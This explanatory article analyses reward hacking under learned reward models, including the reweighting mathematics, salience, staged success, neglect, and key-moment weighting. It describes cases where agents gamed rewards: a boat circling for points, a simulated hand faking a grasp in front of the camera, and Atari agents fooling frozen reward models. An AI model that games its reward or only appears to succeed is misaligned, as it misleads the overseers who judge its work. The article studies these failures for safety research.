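# How policies trained on learned rewards come to look successful without doing the whole task

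## How a policy can raise its reward without doing more of the task

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to do or say, and is now usually a neural network. The reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In chess, the rules of the game determine the reward. Nobody can write down such a rule for a tidy room or a helpful answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on people's judgements to estimate how good the behaviour is.

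The policy then trains on that estimate, which is only a proxy reward. It stands in for true quality, meaning how well the agent did the whole task, measured without the reward model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the signal "at best a proxy objective". Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy without raising the quality. In large models, the policy usually comes to look good under evaluation without meeting the goal behind it, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026). Reward hacking in these models therefore rarely looks like a breakdown.

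One possible reason a policy can raise its reward without doing more of the task is that people judge by what they notice. If they judge mainly by the conspicuous parts of a task, a policy trained on their judgements may get better at those parts and leave the rest undone.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied reward learning to deep neural networks. Contractors watched two short clips of an agent and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not tell. The procedure is much the same for language models, where the starting policy writes two answers to a prompt and a labeller picks the better one.

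To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each behaviour has a reward r, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the evaluator should choose A with probability 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If evaluators chose A over B nine times in ten, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 9, about 2.2. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when the right choice is obvious.

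With this method, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the real reward on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons for each. They also taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons. But the formula has no term for whether the evaluator was right, so the learned reward reflects whatever influenced the evaluator's choices and nothing else.

### Training a policy under a KL penalty

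The policy next trains to maximise the learned reward, normally with a brake. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − b × KL(new policy, starting policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over what the new policy does, of the logarithm of (new probability / old probability). It is zero if nothing has changed. The number b sets the strength of the KL penalty: a large b keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small b lets the reward pull it a long way. (Many papers write β for this number, and some write β for 1/b, which makes them easy to misread.)

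Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the KL penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of behaviour it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse to a single high-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the mathematically optimal policy puts all its probability on whatever scores highest, even if the reward is perfect, so this collapse can happen without any fault in training.

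Most training from human feedback still uses a KL penalty, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to recent large-scale recipes for training reasoning that drop it. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which seems right because it limits how far a flawed reward can move the policy but doesn't fix the flaw.

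### Salience, staged success and neglect

Suppose a robot has to pick up the rubbish on a kitchen floor and put it in a bin. Evaluators judge each attempt from a single photograph that shows the floor but not the bin.

*Salience* is how readily the evaluator notices a feature or event, or the reward model detects it. A bare floor is salient here, but a full bin is not. To test whether salience affects the score, researchers can change a feature while holding true quality fixed, or change true quality while holding the feature fixed, and check whether the score moves. If one bright wrapper in the middle of the floor lowers the reward more than a bagful hidden behind the counter, the score is tracking salience.

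*Staged success* is behaviour that produces the visible signs of success when the whole task has not been done. For example, a robot that is supposed to put rubbish in a bin might shove it behind the counter instead. The term implies no intention, and the policy need not know that anyone is watching. Showing that success is staged requires an independent check of the result. In this example, somebody would open the bin after each high-scoring attempt and count how many attempts left it empty, both before and after training.

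*Neglect* is a fall in performance on the parts of the task that the proxy reward registers weakly or not at all. Here, it is a fall in the share of attempts in which the rubbish reaches the bin. A robot that never used the bin has not come to neglect it, so a claim of neglect needs a baseline. The claim is much stronger with a control, in which the same starting policy trains for as long on true completion of the task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a control in every robot comparison. If bin use falls under the learned reward but not under the control, the learned reward caused the fall.

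A policy can therefore look better than it is without neglecting any part of the task. It can also look better than it is and neglect part of the task while its true success rate rises. People tend to treat evidence of inflated performance, neglect, or a falling success rate as evidence of the other two.

### Which outcomes grow

Write p(y) for how often the starting policy produces outcome y, q(y) for how often the trained policy does, and r(y) for the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

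Σ q(y) r(y) − b Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)].

Both sums run over the same q, so they fit under one logarithm:

−b Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / (p(y) exp(r(y)/b)) ].

The terms p(y) exp(r(y)/b) do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide each of them by it, and they become a proper distribution, say q′. The objective is now b ln Z − b × KL(q, q′). The first part does not depend on q at all. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is q = q′:

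**new frequency = starting frequency × exp(reward / b), rescaled so that the total is one.**

Rafailov and colleagues give the full derivation. Korbak and colleagues interpret the result as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and remarks that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

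Loosening the penalty a little means raising 1/b. Differentiating the logarithm of the rule shows that an outcome's share then grows at a proportional rate equal to its own reward minus the policy's current average reward. Under weak optimisation, that average is still the starting policy's. An outcome's share therefore grows whenever its mean reward exceeds that average, even if genuine success earns more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the equivalent result for language models that agree with a user's mistake.

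Suppose the kitchen robot starts with genuine success (rubbish in the bin) in 20% of attempts, staged success (rubbish behind the counter) in 15% and plain failure (rubbish still on the floor) in 65%. The reward model ranks these outcomes correctly, giving them 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20. The average reward is 0.35, and the two outcomes that clear the floor both score well above it.

At b = 0.2 the multipliers are exp(3.25) = 25.8, exp(3) = 20.1 and exp(1) = 2.7. Multiplying by the starting frequencies gives 5.16, 3.01 and 1.77, which rescale to about 52% genuine success, 30% staged success and 18% plain failure. Genuine success has grown by a factor of 2.6 and staged success has doubled, both at the expense of plain failure. Anyone who sees only the photographs would think success had risen from 35% to 82%, when it had actually risen from 20% to 52%. The robot has become much better at its job,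 but the overestimate has grown from 15 percentage points to 30.

The best policy under this objective does not use the bin every time. A policy that did would earn 0.65, but it lies far from the starting policy, so the penalty would be 0.2 × ln 5, or 0.32, which leaves 0.33. The mixture earns 0.55 and has a penalty of about 0.10, which leaves about 0.45. Moving probability from failure to staged success raises the reward for a small penalty, because the starting policy already stages success fairly often.

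The next version changes only the score for staged success, to 0.70. This is slightly higher than the score for genuine success, which perhaps loses points because crumbs fall on the way to the bin. The table gives the shares of genuine success, staged success and plain failure under each version.

| Penalty b | Staged success scores 0.60 | Staged success scores 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| starting policy | 20 / 15 / 65% | 20 / 15 / 65% |
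| 1 | 26 / 19 / 55% | 26 / 20 / 54% |
| 0.2 | 52 / 30 / 18% | 43 / 42 / 15% |
| 0.1 | 67 / 31 / 2% | 44 / 54 / 2% |
| 0.05 | 78 / 22 / under 1% | 33 / 67 / under 1% |
| 0.02 | 94 / 6 / under 1% | 10 / 90 / under 1% |

The columns are nearly identical at b = 1 but diverge as b falls. When staged success scores 0.60, its share eventually shrinks because the average reward rises above 0.60, leaving staged success below average. When staged success scores 0.70, genuine success loses share in the same way. Its share peaks at about 45% near b = 0.14, where the average reward passes 0.65, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is overoptimisation, training past the point at which a rising proxy reward stops bringing higher true quality. Experiments with real reward models have found curves of this shape.

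Whether the right-hand column shows neglect depends on the baseline. As b falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the rubbish reaches the bin less often, but still more often than before training. The trained robot does worse than it did before training only when b is below about 0.03. A study that compares only the first and last policies could easily miss that the rate had started to fall.

If these scores were Bradley–Terry rewards, a 0.05 lead for staged success would mean that evaluators preferred it in about 51 of 100 comparisons. At b = 0.05, even this small lead multiplies the odds of staging by exp(1), or about 2.7.

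A developer can also reach strong optimisation without setting a small b. Developers commonly train a policy, use the result as the new starting policy, and train again. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with penalty b/k. Four rounds at 0.2 would then lower the robot's genuine success rate from 43% to 33%. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the proxy reward, but true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with the smaller penalty, so true reward depends on the path of training as well as its end point.

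That is one of several ways in which the rule is idealised. It describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. It also only reweights what the starting policy already does, whereas fine-tuning a large network can create new behaviour. For that reason Luo and colleagues, who used the rule to predict when robots would open the wrong drawer, treat it as a first-order description. Finally, each of the three outcomes here has a single score, whereas real outcomes have a spread of scores. Under strong optimisation the highest few scores count for far more than the mean, so a handful of very high-scoring bad answers can make a behaviour grow that would have shrunk under weaker optimisation.

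### How salience gets into the reward

The rule uses the rewards as given. Staged success deserves no more reward than plain failure, so if it scores 0.60 or 0.70, something must have gone wrong before the rule was applied. The error has three possible sources.

A policy can raise its reward without doing more of the task when the evaluator sees only part of what it does. Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors clips lasting one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Nothing outside the clips could affect their choices. In the video game Qbert, human feedback never got the agent past the first level, and they suggest that short clips of that game are confusing and hard to judge. Automatic checkers also have blind spots. Wang and colleagues note that a checker that tests only the final answer gives a sound derivation and a lucky guess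 the same score.

Under the idealised rule, though, a blind spot alone doesn't change the ratio of genuine to staged success. If the two look identical, evaluators split evenly between them, so both get equal rewards and the rule multiplies both by the same factor. The kitchen robot's ratio therefore stays at 20 to 15 for every b. Both shares grow as plain failure becomes rarer, approaching 57% genuine and 43% staged. Under this rule, staged success can overtake genuine success only if it scores higher.

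A policy can raise its reward without doing more of the task when the evaluator sees everything but gives some of it too much weight. Shapira and colleagues analyse the case where raters like answers that agree with the user. Across pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, a Bradley–Terry reward that fits the raters' choices favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters choose agreement 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and in the tenth choose the correction 99 times in 100. The mild preferences contribute +0.18 to the average and the strong one −0.46, so the reward favours correction.

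Measurements suggest that reward models often favour agreeing with a user's error over correcting it. In one study, researchers took many questions containing a user's error, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several fresh answers to each question and kept the top-scoring one, a simple form of optimisation that involves no training. Drawing more answers produced more agreement on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less on the others. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whichever behaviour the reward model favours. Some designers deliberately build reward models that give a few key moments of an attempt more weight than the rest.

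Finally, even when evaluators see everything and weigh it sensibly, the reward model trained on their choices can rely on easier signals. Length, formatting and an authoritative tone are simple to detect and often accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training reduces a complicated judgement to one number. In robotics, Luo and colleagues tested a reward model that responded to whether a drawer had opened, but hardly at all to whether it was the drawer named in the instruction.

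A judge can make errors of this sort and still have high measured accuracy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a toy case in which the starting policy almost always produces a good output. The judge scores the rare bad outputs slightly higher than good ones but is right about everything else. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad and the judge scores them 0.1 higher than good ones. A developer who checks the judge's scores by hand on 100 outputs from the starting policy will find about one mistake, but at b = 0.02 the reweighting rule raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%.

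## Reward models that give extra weight to key moments

The Bradley–Terry formula does not specify how a clip's reward depends on the moments in it. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that every moment counts equally, so a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment. Some designers doubt that people judge clips this way, so they build reward models that give certain moments extra weight. If those moments are the conspicuous ones, a policy might get more reward by repeating them than by finishing the task.

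### The sum of rewards and what it leaves out

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of the rewards within a clip its partial return. Under the partial-return model, the probability that an evaluator prefers clip A to clip B depends only on A's partial return minus B's. Suppose an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that evaluators will split evenly between them, which seems very unlikely.

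Knox and colleagues propose regret instead, a measure of how far the agent fell short of the best possible behaviour. Where actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most that an ideal agent could still earn from a given position. If the agent starts five steps from the goal, V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the wrong direction leave it seven away, and the regret is 4. The regret model predicts that evaluators will choose the first clip about 98% of the time. Where chance plays a part, regret compares each action with the best one available on average, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins.

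To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rules of a simulated delivery job, in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the task. The regret model predicted these better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The advantage was small, since the regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the partial-return model about 54%. Still, people tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed, even when the difference in partial return was the same.

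Another weakness of partial return is that comparisons between clips of equal length can't distinguish a reward for finishing quickly from a reward for never finishing. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change these comparisons, but if the constant turns −1 per step into +1, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that evaluators can recognise good decisions when they see them. *SP3O* (2026) assumes only that evaluators understand how events tend to unfold under the policy they are watching. Under either assumption, an evaluator who gives a lot of weight to the end of a clip may be reasoning well, because the end shows what is likely to happen next. Heavy weight on the final moments therefore does not by itself show that salience has misled the evaluator.

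How evaluators weight what they see also depends on how developers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards judging clips of the same delivery game by partial return or by regret. Showing people one of these measures for each clip, or training them to calculate it, moved their choices towards that measure. The training in partial return still had an effect in a new game, but the training in regret did not, possibly because that training had tired people out.

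The simplest intervention changed only the question evaluators were asked. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in the same game. These groups had only nine or ten people each, so the null results are weak evidence. Still, a developer who asks about immediate outcomes probably steers evaluators towards what happens on screen and away from what the clip leaves undone. Closer agreement with the assumed model also doesn't guarantee a better reward. People whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained in partial return followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their choices performed worse than those learned from the control group's choices. The researchers think this happened because partial return doesn't determine the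 reward.

### The peak–end rule

The usual psychological argument for weighting key moments is the peak–end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes the best-known demonstration. Subjects held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most of them still found painful. Most chose the longer experience when asked which they would rather repeat.

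Another early experiment looks more like clip labelling. In 1993, Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman had people watch short, plotless films and use a slider to report their feelings from moment to moment. According to *From Experience to Memory*, a weighted average of the peak and the end best predicted how people later rated each film as a whole.

The peak-end rule has limits. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people's average discomfort during a demanding mental task helped predict what they remembered, as did the peak and the end. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews evidence that the rule is weaker for everyday episodes with little emotion. When people rated whole days, their average feeling predicted the ratings best, and the end of the day hardly mattered.

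All of these studies asked people about their own feelings, whereas someone who compares two clips of a robot is judging the robot and probably feels very little. Christiano and colleagues' clips also lasted only a second or two, which leaves little time for a distinct peak and end. The closest evidence is about people who label emotions after the event. *PREFAB* (2026) cites a finding that peak–end bias strongly influences these labels, and uses it to argue for labelling only the key moments.

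Researchers who work with robot and game clips have mostly borrowed the peak–end rule without testing it. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, worried that it would distort their evaluators' choices, so they showed the clips side by side in an endless loop. They did not test whether the distortion existed or whether looping reduced it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the rule as inspiration for one of two hypotheses about when people interrupt a robot, which is that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to some peak, then worsen until the person steps in. A search found no direct test of the rule on people comparing robot or game clips. It is plausible that these evaluators give too much weight to vivid moments, but this is still a guess.

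### What a policy gains by repeating a vivid event

If evaluators do give too much weight to vivid moments, the consequences can be severe. Suppose a robot has to put toys in a box, and the true quality of a clip is the sum of the robot's progress at each step. In a steady clip, the robot pushes small toys towards the box, while in a vivid clip it lifts a large toy high in the air.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | True return | Return if the lift counts double |
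|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady clip | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vivid clip | 0.1 | 0.7 (lift) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

An evaluator who adds up the progress correctly has no reason to prefer either clip, but one who counts the lift double prefers the vivid clip about 67% of the time. A reward model that adds up rewards across steps can fit those choices by giving the lift a reward of 1.4 instead of 0.7.

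Suppose the robot lifts the toy, lowers it to the floor and lifts it again. Lowering the toy undoes the progress from lifting it, so the lowering has a true value of −0.7 and a full cycle has a true value of 0. But if the reward model scores the lift at 1.4 and the lowering correctly at −0.7, each two-step cycle earns 0.7. Over 20 steps, repeated lifting earns a proxy reward of 7 without doing any real work, while steady work earns 5 and does 5 units of real work. Under the reweighting rule with b = 1, this difference of 2 multiplies the odds of repeated lifting over steady work by about 7.4.

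Steady work earns 0.5 in two steps, so repeated lifting earns more only if the reward model multiplies the lift's value by more than about 1.7. With a smaller multiplier, repeated lifting still earns more than doing nothing, which could matter if steady work is hard to learn. The problem comes from overweighting an event without overweighting whatever undoes it. If evaluators found the lowering as vivid as the lift, both would count double and the cycle would again be worth nothing.

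An evaluator who judges a clip by its peak is no more impressed by ten lifts than by one. The reward model rewards all ten because it represents the evaluator's judgement as a sum over the moments in the clip. Developers who keep collecting comparisons during training may be able to correct this, since evaluators will start to see clips in which the policy repeatedly lifts and lowers the same toy and leaves the box empty.

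### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that every moment counts equally. It cites Kahneman's work on memorable moments and an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer and moved their eyes more when a large reward or penalty was at stake. Its reward model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it scores a clip as follows.

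The network first processes the states and actions in order and computes a reward r_t for each step. This reward can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, whereas the usual reward model uses only the current state and action. A reward for a double backflip, for example, has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned.

A second layer then looks at the whole clip at once. Each step divides a fixed amount of attention among all the steps, and the importance weight w_t is the average share that step t receives. The weights add up to one. The clip's score is the weighted sum

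w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps, 100 in these experiments. Finally, the two clips' scores go into the Bradley–Terry formula, and training adjusts the rewards and the weights together to fit the evaluators' choices.

The learned weights do tend to be higher at dramatic moments. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze, they rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

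But Kim and colleagues train the policy on r_t alone, without the weights. In the toy example, the reward model can explain the evaluators' choices by giving the lift a reward of 0.7 and twice the usual weight. The policy is then trained only on the 0.7, and repeated lifting earns nothing. So a reward model with explicit weights could keep the evaluators' preference for vivid events from affecting the policy. However, a reward of 1.4 with ordinary weight fits the choices about as well, because the comparisons constrain only the weighted sum. Training is therefore not guaranteed to find the harmless explanation.

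Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 comparisons for each dataset themselves, then trained policies on fixed collections of recorded behaviour. The table gives average true performance. For the robot-arm tasks this is a success rate, and for the others it is a score on a scale where an expert gets 100. One comparison method uses a reward that depends only on the current step. The other uses an LSTM, an older kind of memory network, and weights every step equally.

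| Tasks | Current step only | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

On AntMaze, most of Preference Transformer's gain probably comes from a better network or from the use of history, rather than from modelling how people weight key moments. In the paper's control experiment, a script produced the labels by adding up the true reward with equal weights, so they contained no human emphasis to capture. Preference Transformer still scored 50.0, against 26.3 for the current-step reward.

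On walking and hopping, the weighted reward's advantage over the current-step reward nearly disappears with scripted labels (80.1 against 79.6), as one would expect if the weights captured something about human judgment. However, most of the advantage with human labels comes from one of the four datasets, where the current-step reward did very badly and its results varied widely between runs.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) later compared the same methods in *PrefMMT*. Using Kim and colleagues' labels, they also found a large gain on AntMaze (41.1 against 17.3). They found no gain on four robot-arm tasks with their own labels (62.3 against 63.3). These scores measure how well the policies did the tasks, so they are good evidence that learned weights don't necessarily lower true performance. Neither group measured whether the policies looked better than they were.

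### Hindsight PRIOR

Preference Transformer uses its weights to help explain the evaluators' choices but leaves them out of the reward. *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) builds the emphasis into the reward itself. Many different rewards fit the same comparisons. If an evaluator prefers a clip in which a robot opens a door, the credit could go to grasping the handle, pulling it or an irrelevant twitch along the way. The paper's method, Hindsight PRIOR, favours rewards that give more credit to the moments that best predict what happens next.

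One method finds the key moments by training a world model, a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions so far. Its attention weights show how much each earlier step contributed to the prediction. The method then adds up the reward model's rewards for a clip and divides the total among the steps in proportion to this attention, which gives each step a target reward. If the total is 10 and the attention shares are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, the targets are 1, 1, 7 and 1. Training pulls the reward model's rewards towards these targets while also fitting the evaluators' preferences.

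Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. On a scale where 1 is the performance of a policy trained on the true reward, it averaged 0.66 on the arm tasks and 0.59 on locomotion. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, averaged 0.56 and 0.48. On a window-opening task, Hindsight PRIOR did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with perfect labels. Dividing the total reward equally among the steps worked about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain seems to depend on which steps get the credit.

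The experiments show that the world model's attention is a useful guide to assigning credit. But a script generated all of the labels by adding up the true reward, so the experiments don't show that people attend to the same moments. Verma and Metcalf list this as an untested assumption.

Attention shares are never negative, so each target has the same sign as the clip's total. If the robot drops something halfway through a clip with a positive total, and the drop is highly predictive of what follows, the target for the drop is large and positive. The preference data should counteract this, but only if evaluators have compared enough clips with and without drops. When Verma and Metcalf made the attention term so strong that it outweighed the preferences, the policy learned nothing.

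*LaGEA* (2025) deliberately gives extra weight to key frames from a robot's camera images, favouring frames that look similar to the goal, change quickly or mark a sharp turn. These weights scale part of the policy's reward, which concentrates feedback on moments such as approach and contact. This is sensible if frames that look close to the goal show a robot that is close to it. If they don't, the extra weight will go to frames in which the policy only appears to succeed.

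### Value learning can also overrate peaks

A policy may pursue vivid events even when the reward is correct. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward expected from that state onward. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) report in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* that this estimate can itself be biased towards peaks.

They built a small environment with two doors. Behind one, the agent receives a reward of 2 at each of ten steps. Behind the other, it receives 10 at the third step, 6 at the tenth and nothing at the rest. With later rewards discounted by 5% a step, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the peaked path 12.81. The eligibility trace setting, λ, controls how far credit for a reward spreads back to earlier states. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, a small neural network nevertheless learned to assign a higher value to the peaked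 path.

Veselý and colleagues explain that a large, unexpected reward causes a large change in the network's weights. Because all states share those weights, one large change can outweigh many small ones. The bias disappeared when they switched from plain gradient descent to RMSprop, an optimiser that scales down unusually large updates.

The loss function in the paper suggests a more mundane explanation. It multiplies the error at each successive step by another factor of λ. At λ = 0.3, an error at the third step counts for 0.09 of one at the first, and an error at the tenth for about 0.00002. A network trained this way might learn very little about the later steps, and over the first four steps the peaked path is better (9.0 against 7.4 after discounting). If so, the result comes from the network's neglect of later steps and has little to do with the height of the peak. Moving the peak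 to the eighth step would help distinguish the two explanations.

In either case, the evidence comes from one tiny environment, and the network only estimated values and did not choose a door. RMSprop and similar optimisers are standard in deep reinforcement learning, so the effect may be rare in practice. The effect is still a reason to check the learning algorithm before blaming the reward model when a policy favours vivid events.

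### Evidence that emphasis causes staged success

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that varies a reward's emphasis on key moments and measures staged success. In earlier work, Verma and Metcalf varied the emphasis by sharpening the attention weights so that the most important steps received even more of the credit, and performance stayed about the same. But they used scripted labels and measured only true performance, so evaluators had no opportunity to be fooled.

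The closest recent experiment, in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), trained an agent to edit video. One version earned reward only for the final outcome. Another also earned a process reward from a judge that scored each turn. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after the 30th training update while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued calling tools to gather evidence and often never delivered an edit. It reached its length limit in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the agent trained on outcomes alone.

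This is strong evidence of neglect, because the outcome-only agent serves as a control. It is not staged success, because anyone who checks for a result would see that the agent delivered nothing. The process reward also covered every turn, not just a few key moments.

Gradually reducing the weight on the process reward during training largely fixed the problem. On three of the four types of editing task, the agent averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it averaged with outcome rewards alone. On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone. Rewarding intermediate steps therefore helped early in training and did harm only when it continued at full strength.

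## A robot hand that only seemed to grasp, and other early cases

One of the best-known early cases also rewarded intermediate steps, although the reward there was a game's own score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

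The learning algorithm did its job here. Circling earned more points than the agent could have earned by completing the course normally, so a better algorithm would have circled too. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, class the targets as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for steps on the way to a goal. They note that shaping can change the best policy unless it is potential-based. Ignoring discounting, a potential-based reward gives every position a value Φ and pays the agent

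Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

for each move. If Φ is minus the number of metres to the finish, going from 500 metres to 400 earns 100 and drifting back costs 100, so a full circle earns nothing. The targets paid out on every lap, much as the overweighted lift in the toy-box example paid out on every cycle.

The boat earned a high proxy reward without finishing the race, but it's a poor example of a policy that only looks successful, because anyone watching would have seen that something was wrong. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That seems right for the boat, but training on human feedback soon led to a failure that was harder to see.

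### The grasping illusion

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind released the preference-learning method of Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), includes a case that is not in the paper. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects, and evaluators judged its behaviour from video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

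Because a single camera gives a flat picture, a hand in front of a ball can look as if it is grasping the ball. The evaluators therefore rewarded whatever looked like a grasp. More evaluators would not have helped much, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but everyone watching from the same angle is liable to make the same mistake.

Under the reweighting rule, behaviours that look identical keep their starting ratio. This may explain why the hand hovered even though a real grasp would have looked at least as good. Grasping takes coordination, so an untrained hand is more likely to pass in front of the ball by chance. Suppose it covers the ball in 1% of attempts and grasps it in 0.01%. About 99% of the apparent grasps will then be fake, however strong the optimisation. On this account, a hand first trained on demonstrations of grasping might have learned to grasp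 properly, even with the same camera and evaluators.

OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", but trial and error is enough to explain the result. The developers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem but gives no grasping rates from before or after the change. The case is good evidence that a policy can look successful without doing the task, but not that it neglected a task it could do, since nothing suggests that the hand had ever grasped reliably.

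The white lines changed what the evaluators could see without changing the learning algorithm. This is a natural remedy when evaluators have only a partial view of the task. Later theoretical work formalizes that problem, which still affects robots whose rewards come from camera images.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues report a different failure, in the video game Pong. In one experiment, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program with access to the true score had labelled the clips, so no evaluator had made a mistake.

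The problem arose because the agent's behaviour changed during training while the reward model stayed fixed. The reward model was trained on clips of an agent that could barely play, and it captured only part of the true reward. A beginner at Pong loses many more points than it wins, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing points and very little about winning them.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues examined frozen reward models more closely. They trained agents on nine Atari games, starting from an expert's demonstrations. As each agent trained, its reward model kept learning too, from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program again picked the better clip using the true score. The researchers then took the reward model from each game's best run, froze it and trained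 a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents whose reward model had kept learning, although having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. It did much worse in three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), where the predicted reward rose steeply during training while the game score collapsed.

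The paper links to videos of these agents, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes what they did:

| Game | What the agent did | What the reward model mistook it for |
|---|---|---|
| Hero | fired shots that barely missed a spider | shooting the spider |
| Montezuma's Revenge | moved as if to take a key, without taking it | taking the key |
| Private Eye | made moves that seemed to lead to a suspect's capture | capturing the suspect |

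According to *Goal Misgeneralisation*, another version of the list, the Private Eye agent kept looking left and right.

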